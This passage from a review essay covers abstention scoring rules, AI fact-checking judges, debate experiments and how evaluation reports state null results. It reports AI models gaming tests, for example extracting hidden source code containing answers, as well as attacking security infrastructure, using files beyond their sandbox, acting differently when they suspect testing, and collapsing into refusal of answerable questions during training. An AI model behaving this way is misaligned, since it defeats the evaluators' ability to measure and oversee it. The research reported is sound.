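Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models still state falsehoods confidently after developers have tried to train the habit out of them. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Their remedy is to tell the model the scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Answering then pays when

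*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering, *p* = 0.6 | Average score for answering, *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
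| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | +0.5 |

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A model that is 60% confident should answer when *t* is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. The penalty works like the ratio of harms in a criminal trial, where treating a false conviction as nine times as bad as a false acquittal also gives a threshold of 0.9.

For claims that are either true or false, the penalty has to be greater than 1, because the likelier of the two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, guessing therefore never scores worse on average than "undecided". At *t* = 0.9, a model should say "undecided" whenever its probability for the claim is between 0.1 and 0.9. Several recent training methods start from rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Those rewards make sense for questions with many possible answers, but they give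 an AI judge no reason to mark a true-or-false claim "undecided".

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the same rule, points out that the rule supplies an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model's confidence matches its true chance of success.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

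The same experiment shows why a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a change that makes a model more reliable. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With ordinary questions and no stated rule, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

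A model can also abstain often without responding to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the abstention rate, but instead reduced it by less than one percentage point.

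The models with the extra line abstained far too often, answering only 7% of questions at a threshold of 0.5. Moon compared this with applying the threshold outside the model, using software that estimated how likely each answer was to be right from the model's own judgment of it. At the same threshold, the software let through 46% of answers, and 71% of those were correct.

The models struggled to apply the rule as well as to judge how likely they were to be right. In another test, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but the threshold barely affected how often either abstained on its own answers.

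These models are far weaker than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, so the results may not carry over to leading systems. But they show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model adjusts its answers to the stakes. To check for that, an evaluator has to vary the threshold and see whether the answers change.

Models may still use their confidence to choose which questions to skip, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that they do. Its experiment recorded models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, asked the same questions again with the option to abstain, and then related abstention to confidence, controlling for each question's difficulty. But a model that skips the questions it is least sure about could still skip far too many or too few.

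### Training models to abstain

Developers can build the rule into training instead of the prompt, but it is hard to make a model abstain the right amount. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on medical multiple-choice questions. The 2-billion-parameter Granite model went from almost never abstaining at a reward of −0.5 to always abstaining at 0.3. At 0.3, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 41% of questions and cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions, the method had little effect because the models rarely said "I don't know" and so rarely earned the reward.

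*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can end in total refusal. Suppose a model answers nearly everything, and the penalty for wrong answers is high enough that it loses points on average. The quickest way to improve its score is to answer all questions less often, including those it would get right. As it answers less, it gets fewer chances to learn that some answers would have earned points. Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the pull of that penalty weakens by the same factor.

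The average reward meanwhile climbs towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in Che and colleagues' experiments stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a larger model eventually recovered. Their full proof doesn't cover ordinary language models, so the experiments are the better evidence that the collapse happens in practice. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Once every sampled response to a question is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, and a method that learns by comparing them has nothing to learn from.

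A common way of rescaling rewards can also erase the intended threshold. The method samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer's rescaled reward is −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. If that one answer is right instead, it gets +2.6. A model that almost always abstains therefore learns as if the penalty were 1, which puts the threshold at 0.5 even if the developer chose 0.9.

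Two other proposals adjust the reward for abstaining to each question. In *TIAR* (2026), the reward runs from +1 when all the model's attempts at a question fail to −1 when all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which covers models that search for information, starts from 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success, then lowers the reward if the model refuses too much and raises it if the model refuses too little. These schemes may prevent a collapse, and they give a stronger incentive to answer very easy questions and abstain on very hard ones. But under both basic formulas, answering and abstaining still have the same expected reward when the chance of success is 0.5, so a developer who wants the model to answer only when it is 90% confident needs a different formula.

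Che and colleagues recommend giving the model no option to abstain during training. The model always answers and states a confidence *c*, and the developer later withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. Training rewards right answers and also scores the stated confidence, for instance with a Brier score, which subtracts (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and *c*² if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.5 and 0.30 if it reports 1, so it scores best by reporting its actual chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had already combined rewards for correctness and calibration in this way, and reports that both improved.

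This seems better than giving a fixed reward for "undecided", because one trained model can serve users with different thresholds. But it doesn't always work. When Moon trained a small model to state calibrated confidence with a different method, two of three attempts produced a model that reported 29% confidence for almost every answer.

Calibration can also fail to carry over to new questions. Moon adjusted the outside software on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set at a threshold of 0.75, where it scored worse than answering nothing. This matters for unsettled claims because a Brier score can't be computed without a known answer. If the programmer's function takes one 32-bit integer, a computer can test every input and then score a model's confidence in her claim. But the model's confidence can't be scored if the function takes two 64-bit integers and nobody has a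 proof or a counterexample, so the model has to learn how confident to be from claims that somebody could settle.

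## Do human and AI judges separate unsupported claims from false ones?

Rewarding a verdict of "undecided" only helps if judges can tell when it is correct. The most direct evidence on this comes from automated fact-checking, where researchers have long labeled false and unsupported claims separately.

### Fact-checking labels

FEVER, a dataset from 2018, consists of short claims that a system has to check against Wikipedia. Each claim is labeled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". AVeriTeC, a 2023 dataset of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence. Its labels roughly correspond to the four standings in bilateral evaluation, but the fourth label also covers cherry-picking, where a claim may be technically true but misleading.

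Two well-known tools for grading longer texts don't separate false claims from unsupported ones. FActScore (2023) splits a text such as a biography into small claims and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) does something similar with web search results. Both mark a claim "not supported" whether the evidence contradicts it or never mentions it.

Suppose two biographies contain 20 claims each, and the evidence supports 16 in each. The remaining four claims are wrong dates in one biography and details of a childhood nobody has written about in the other. Both biographies score 80%. That score shows how much of the text the evidence supports, but not how much of it is wrong.

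*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, tries to prevent this confusion by instructing the judge to call a claim refuted only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts it. If an article says that a company dates from 1850 and the evidence gives 1920, the claim is refuted. If the evidence doesn't mention the company, the verdict has to be "insufficient". According to the paper, a judge without this rule would count a lack of evidence as refutation and so exaggerate the number of false claims.

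### Do models call unsupported claims true or false?

When models can label a claim true, false or unsupported, calling unsupported claims true seems to be a bigger problem than calling them false. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested this with decisions of New York's highest court. Lawyers often follow a citation with a short note about what the case decided, and each of the 3,396 test claims imitates such a note. For the unsupported claims, a model added plausible details that weren't in the decision, such as a precedent the court never cited. Seven models then graded every claim, with access to the full decision.

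| Correct label | Models said "not found" | Models said "supported" | Models said "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not found | 79.2% | 15.4% | 5.4% |
| Refuted | 1.4% | 4.3% | 94.3% |
| Supported | 0.2% | 97.8% | 2.0% |

The models called unsupported claims "supported" nearly three times as often as they called them "refuted". *VISTA* (2025), which grades claims made in conversations, found a similar pattern with GPT-5. Of 213 claims that lacked evidence, GPT-5 labelled 140 correctly, called 41 verified and 11 contradicted.

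This makes a "refuted" verdict more trustworthy than a "supported" one, at least on Demir and Canbaz's claims, half of which were false. About 96% of the "refuted" verdicts on those claims were right, compared with about 80% of the "supported" verdicts.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Llama 3.3 70B called 49% of the unsupported legal claims "supported", while Gemini 3 Flash did so for less than 4%. (Demir and Canbaz had also used Gemini 3 Flash to help build the dataset, which may have given it an advantage.)

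Some of these errors come from models using information from their training. One claim said an appeal concerned leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The court's decision cites the relevant section of traffic law only by number. That section does cover this offense, so the claim is accurate, but nobody could learn this from the decision alone. Models often labeled the claim "supported". That is a mistake when checking whether the cited decision backs up the claim, though hardly one when checking whether the claim is true.

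Other models make the opposite mistake and answer "not enough evidence" too often. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares three models on scientific claims.

| Model | Unsupported claims called "supported" (of about 1,026) | Supported claims called "not enough evidence" (of 858) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 35 | 289 |
| Llama 3.1 | 65 | 206 |

The third model, Mistral, labelled 179 of the unsupported claims "supported", five times as many as Qwen3. Qwen3 applied that label less readily, so it also missed a third of the claims that the evidence did support.

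The same paper tested adding a smaller model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. Whenever this model disagreed with the language model, the final answer became "not enough evidence". With Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overturned 133 correct ones. The language models were right in about three quarters of the disagreements, so replacing their answers usually made the verdicts worse. Disagreement between two graders is poor evidence that a claim is unsettled when one is much better than the other.

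Using a bigger model doesn't reliably prevent excessive caution. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes ten AI judges that received the same evidence for 215 claims officially labeled "supported" or "refuted". Every judge answered "not enough information" for some of them. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did so for 37 claims and a 122-billion-parameter one for 28. For 26 claims, at least seven of the ten judges gave this answer. The paper doesn't call all of these answers errors, because the evidence may have been incomplete. If it was, "not enough information" was the right answer, even though the claim itself was true or false.

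*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that judges use both "insufficient" and "conflicting" less than they should. In one panel of models, judges gave a definite verdict on 18.7% of claims with conflicting evidence and 17.1% of claims with insufficient evidence. The similar rates suggest that the judges are generally too reluctant to leave a claim undecided, not just when evidence conflicts.

So AI judges don't seem to err in a single direction. The material they judge probably explains part of the difference. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that models overuse "not enough information" mainly on informal or scientific claims, where a search often finds related documents that don't settle the claim. On AVeriTeC, models have trouble with both labels for undecided claims. The table gives scores for each label on a scale from 0 to 1.

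| Method | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Llama 70B with retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Llama 70B is far better than guessing at identifying supported and refuted claims, but only slightly better than guessing at identifying claims that lack evidence. The word-frequency classifier, which can't process arguments, scored highest of any method on "not enough information".

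Such low scores may reflect badly defined labels as well as bad judges. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* suggests that AVeriTeC's definition of "conflicting" is too loose. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a tighter one, counting evidence as conflicting only if well-grounded findings both support and refute some part of the claim and nothing resolves the difference. The official labels also contain mistakes. When *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) rechecked 1,749 fact-checking examples, 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous, so a difference of a few percentage points between two judges means very little.

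### Asking a model to verify and to refute

Allen and colleagues use bilateral evaluation, which replaces a list of labels with two separate prompts, one on whether the model can verify a claim and one on whether it can refute it. The model must end its first answer with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY", and its second with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". Software sends each prompt several times and takes the majority answer.

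The judge rates a claim true only if the pair of answers is "yes, no", and false only if it is "no, yes". It abstains if the pair is "yes, yes" or "no, no", as it does on the claim about the discovery of America in 1492, which the model could neither verify nor refute.

Allen and colleagues tested this on two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers, half of them right. One set had difficult science questions from GPQA, and the other had short factual questions from SimpleQA. Three large and three small models judged the answers using a single true-or-false question, with no option to abstain, and also using the two separate questions. The table gives macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. For the two-question method, the score covers only cases where the judge gave a verdict.

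| Question set and models | F1 with one question | F1 with two questions | Share of cases with a verdict, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, large models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA, small models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA, large models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA, small models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

The verdicts became more reliable, but the judges abstained on 41% to 50% of cases. The two-question method also took 2.6 to 3 times as long and used about twice as much text.

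Treating the F1 scores as accuracies gives a rough comparison of the two methods. On GPQA, the large models got about 63% right and 37% wrong with one question. With two questions, they got 41% right and 18% wrong, and abstained on the rest. They lost slightly more right answers than wrong ones, so asking two questions is better only if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right one does good.

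The two-question judge seems to abstain on hard cases. If the single-question judge was equally accurate on the cases both decided, it was right on only about 54% of the rest, barely better than chance. But the single-question judge never abstained, so the experiment doesn't show whether the second question helps or abstaining alone would be enough. A judge that answered one question and withheld its least confident verdicts might do equally well with less work.

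The reasons for abstaining are less informative than the pairs make them seem. With one style of prompt on SimpleQA, GPT models gave "yes, yes" for 59% of claims and almost never gave "no, no". Claude models gave "yes, yes" for about 20% and "no, no" for 30%. The models judged the same claims, so the difference must come from the models rather than the evidence. A GPT model that answers "yes, yes" may just be good at arguing for whatever the prompt asks for, so its answer doesn't show that the evidence conflicts.

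A verdict of "both" supported and refuted is more useful when the support and the refutation come from different sources. In another demonstration, a reasoning program started with 228 statements about medicines and used general rules to derive 712 more. The method found 92 contradictions that pointed to medically significant errors, such as the conclusion that opioids aren't addictive. The support came from the rules and the refutation from the language model, so a database maintainer would know to look for a faulty rule.

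Someone knew whether each proposed answer in the main experiment was right or wrong. A result of "no, no" therefore meant that the model lacked knowledge or was too cautious, never that nobody could settle the claim.

### A third signal inside the model

A model might answer "true" or "false" even when there is an internal signal that it has no information about the claim. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked for such a signal in the numbers that models compute while processing text.

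They define the three possibilities relative to *K*, the knowledge that a model has picked up in training. A statement φ is

- true for the model if P(φ | *K*) is at least some threshold ζ;
- false for the model if P(not-φ | *K*) is at least some threshold ξ;
- neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds.

If both thresholds are 0.8, and a model gives a statement a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.4, the statement is labelled "neither". The label depends on the model's knowledge rather than the evidence people have, so a claim that geographers settled long ago can still be "neither" for a model that never encountered it. The scheme also has no label for a statement that a model both supports and contradicts, which is what GPT models did with most claims in Allen and colleagues' test.

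Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets with a total of 22,655 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half contain the word "not". It is hard to find out what a model has never learned, so they invented names for the "neither" statements. Examples are "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

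To look for the signal, they trained probes. As a model reads a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights until the total predicts a label. Many earlier probes used a single scale running from false to true, and looked only at the activations for the end of the sentence. The new method works differently:

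1. It trains three probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither".
2. Each probe looks at the whole sentence and learns which parts carry the signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can make the sentence true or false.
3. A further calculation turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. A calibration step uses these probabilities to produce a set of possible labels, chosen so that the set contains the right label with a guaranteed frequency, such as 90%. The set may contain two labels if the evidence is unclear.

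Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. The older probes often classified statements with invented names as "true" or "false" with high confidence, even with an added "neither" option. Asking the models directly in a multiple-choice question didn't work well either, because each model tended to favour one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. Their new method was better at separating true, false and "neither" statements, and it also outperformed the other methods on a topic it hadn't been trained on.

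The results also count against a single scale from false to true. If there were one, the weights that detect truth would be the weights that detect falsehood with their signs reversed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found weights that weren't close to exact opposites, and the better probe's weights were less opposed than the other probe's.

These findings suggest that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. But a probe can predict a label from information that the model itself doesn't use. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore shifted the activations in the direction their probe associated with truth, and measured whether the correct ending of a sentence became more likely relative to a random one. It did, with an effect of 0.44 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.16 for the weakest of the older probes. They ran this test only for "true", so it provides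 no evidence that models use the signal for "neither".

It's also unclear what that signal represents. All the "neither" statements contain invented names, such as Staakess and Marbate, so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar words. It might well miss that a claim in familiar words, such as "this function never returns a negative number", is unsettled. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as a substitute for unknown or ambiguous facts. Open mathematical conjectures and true statements about events after a model's training would be harder tests.

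The "true" and "false" labels have a related problem. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that learned nothing about Bissau has no basis for treating it as false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier work for assuming that a model agrees with the official labels, but their own training data still partly relies on this assumption. A probe's success shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the labels people chose. It doesn't show whether the model treats a statement as true, in the sense that it would rely on it elsewhere.

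### Verified quotations in debate

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates in which judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could support their answers with quotations, which software marked as verified if they matched the story word for word and as unverified otherwise. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

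"Verified" means only that the quoted words are in the story, not that they support the debater's answer. A debater can quote a character who is lying, or leave out the next sentence. "Unverified" means that those exact words aren't in the story, which the software can establish because it has the complete text. But a quotation with one wrong word gets the same mark as an invented one, so the event an unverified quotation describes may still have happened.

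Even this limited check seems important. Khan and colleagues point out that, without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the original would have no way to tell. They limit their conclusions to debates where debaters can provide verified evidence.

### Debate judges who had to choose

Khan and colleagues' judges had to choose between two answers and couldn't decline. Nor could judges in the other main debate experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 whether claims about the disease were true or false. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people and several AI models to choose between two statements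 about little-known scientific and technological developments.

All three studies compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong about half the time. The table shows how often judges were right. For Khan and colleagues, the "no help" column comes from separate judges who saw only the question and the two answers. In the other two studies, it comes from the same judges' answers before the debate.

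| Study and judges | No help | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI | 48% | 76% | 54% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 76.6% |

Debate helped people in all three studies, although Carro and colleagues' human judges still did only slightly better than chance. Their low starting point was partly deliberate, since about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Results were mixed for AI judges without hidden texts. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in the same experiment, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline wasn't statistically significant.

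### Confidence as a substitute for "undecided"

Judges in these studies could express doubt by reporting low confidence. For one form of debate, Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence. This left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. If overall accuracy was 88%, the discarded verdicts were right about 77% of the time, so these judges were often less sure than they should have been.

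Confidence predicted accuracy less well for Carro and colleagues' human judges than for Khan and colleagues'. Carro and colleagues' debate judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they reported at least 75% confidence. Raising the threshold to 85% left only 28% of the verdicts and increased accuracy to just 75%. Several things could explain the difference between the studies, including the lack of verified quotations in Carro and colleagues' debates and Khan and colleagues' training and selection of judges.

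Rahman and colleagues scored their judges' confidence with a Brier score, on which lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who could never tell, and so reported 50% confidence in every verdict, would score 0.25. The judges' stated confidence was therefore only slightly more informative than this baseline after debate, and worse than it after consultancy.

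### Wrongful acceptances

A single persuasive adviser can talk people out of a correct view. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and judges kept the right answer in only 49% of them. Judges with mainstream views switched from right to wrong less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%).

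AI judges have a similar weakness. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, let a model choose which of two answers to defend. In consultancy, where the model argued alone, weaker AI judges were as likely to follow it whether its answer was right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent defended the other answer, they were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. These judges also had to pick one of the two answers.

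Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, directly measured how often judges accepted wrong solutions. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker judge then had to call the solution correct or incorrect. For three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed.

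Debate made no clear difference for the other two combinations. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. They treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise rather than a claim to check. An unverified objection can then affect the verdict just because somebody made it.

### What a forced choice can't show

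None of these experiments shows whether debate judges recognise an unsettled claim. Suppose that in 20 of 100 debates, the evidence available to the judge favours neither side. One judge recognises all 20 and tosses a coin for each. Another recognises none of them and picks whichever debater sounds better. If sounding better is unrelated to being right in those debates, both judges will be right in about half of them, so their accuracy won't show which judge recognised the unsettled claims.

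Confidence ratings could reveal the difference, since a judge who is guessing should report about 50%. But researchers would have to deliberately include debates about claims that are neither verified nor refuted, and know which debates those were. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that earlier readers had rated unambiguous, which makes sense for measuring accuracy but excludes these debates. The other studies also used questions with known answers.

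Forcing a group of judges to agree can make them less accurate. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discuss it. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% when the panel was free to disagree. Requiring consensus also removed the split votes that would have warned readers that the question was in doubt.

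Researchers could easily adapt Khan and colleagues' design by adding questions that the story leaves open, such as what a character did before the first page, and assigning two debaters to argue for different answers. Judges would have a third option, "the story doesn't settle this". The researchers could then compare how often judges choose it for open questions and for answerable ones. They would need both rates, because a judge who chose it for half of all questions would catch many of the open ones without being able to tell them from answerable ones.

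## How should an evaluation report state a result that settles nothing?

An evaluator who tests an AI model for a dangerous capability often ends up with a claim that is neither verified nor refuted. She can describe the result in her own words, but some common wordings make it sound more settled than it is. Reports often run three sentences together:

- "We found no evidence of the capability" describes what a search turned up.
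- "We found evidence that the capability is absent" describes the model.
- "We cannot rule out the capability" describes what the evidence leaves open.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times to break into a test server, and it fails each time. She has found no evidence that it can, but she can't rule it out, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. Her result is worth reporting as evidence that the model lacks the capability only if her tests would probably have found it.

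Developers usually publish their results in a "system card" when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive hacking capabilities, which means that evaluators looked for evidence and did not find it. On biology, it reports that the model didn't improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. This is evidence that the capability is absent, because evaluators saw the model fail at something the dangerous task requires.

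### Zero successes in *n* trials

The programmer's 200 passed tests left open a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The same calculation works for a model that fails *n* independent attempts in a row. The highest success rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with those failures is the one that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is approximately 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound. The last column of the table shows why a low bound may not be reassuring when someone can make repeated attempts.

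| Failures in a row | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound | Chance of at least one success in 100 further tries, at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 10% |

After ten failures, the model may still succeed a quarter of the time. After 300, it succeeds at most about 1% of the time. That rate is good enough if one success does little harm, but not if an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying.

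The bound also holds only if the trials resemble the situations readers care about. If the evaluator ran ten tasks thirty times each, and the model either can or can't do each task, her 300 failures are about as much evidence as ten. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the bound covers only how it behaves when it has that suspicion. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest model voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

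A report of zero cases should include the number of trials. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and the newer GPT-6 Astra made no attempts. The paper doesn't give the number of tests. Even ten would be strong evidence that Astra does this less often than Sol, since a model with Sol's rate would have less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of making no attempt. But ten tests would not rule out a rate of 26% for Astra.

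### "No meaningful difference"

Evaluators also compare two models, or people with and without AI, and often report that a difference was "not significant". As Altman and Bland warned, that may only mean that the study was too small. An equivalence test is what supports the stronger statement that there is no meaningful difference:

1. Before looking at the results, choose the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin.
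2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference.
3. Claim "no meaningful difference" only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

If the true difference is as large as the margin, this procedure wrongly declares the two equivalent at most 5% of the time.

Anthropic's sandbox tests allow a simple example. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside its sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Assume 1,800 independent scenarios for each model and a margin of two percentage points. The 90% interval then runs from 1.2 points lower for Mythos to 0.8 points higher, so "no meaningful difference" is justified. With only 100 scenarios per model, the same percentages would give an interval from about 4.3 points lower to 3.9 points higher, and the claim would be unsupported. (These intervals are calculated here from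 the published percentages and don't come from Anthropic.)

If only an increase would be dangerous, the evaluator can ignore the lower end of the interval and check that the upper end is below the margin.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

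The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Low completion rates caused most of this uncertainty. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If a doubling and no effect had seemed equally likely beforehand, the trial's failure to detect an effect would lower the probability of a doubling only from 0.5 to about 0.40, by the earlier calculation for searches that find nothing.

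Other results leaned towards a benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then fitted a model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The upper end matches the one for the main outcome, but it comes from a different calculation. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little, though the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results.

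Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the AI models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This is defensible if "substantially" means by a factor of more than about 2.6. Many readers would probably call a doubling substantial too, and the trial doesn't rule one out. An equivalence test with a doubling as the margin would fail, because even a 90% interval for the main outcome extends a little above 2.

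Hong and colleagues say that the trial was underpowered and that its low completion rates limit what it can show. They also warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The participants had mid-2025 models, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. But these warnings come late in a long paper, and a summary is likely to repeat the abstract instead. A safer sentence would be: "Four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it succeeded, too few to show whether AI doubles the success rate."

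A much larger trial could rule out a doubling of the success rate. If AI makes no difference and 6.6% of people succeed either way, the trial would need roughly 360 people in each group, by a standard approximation, to have an 80% chance of ruling it out.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

More data helps less when the result depends on how evaluators count successes. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

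| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
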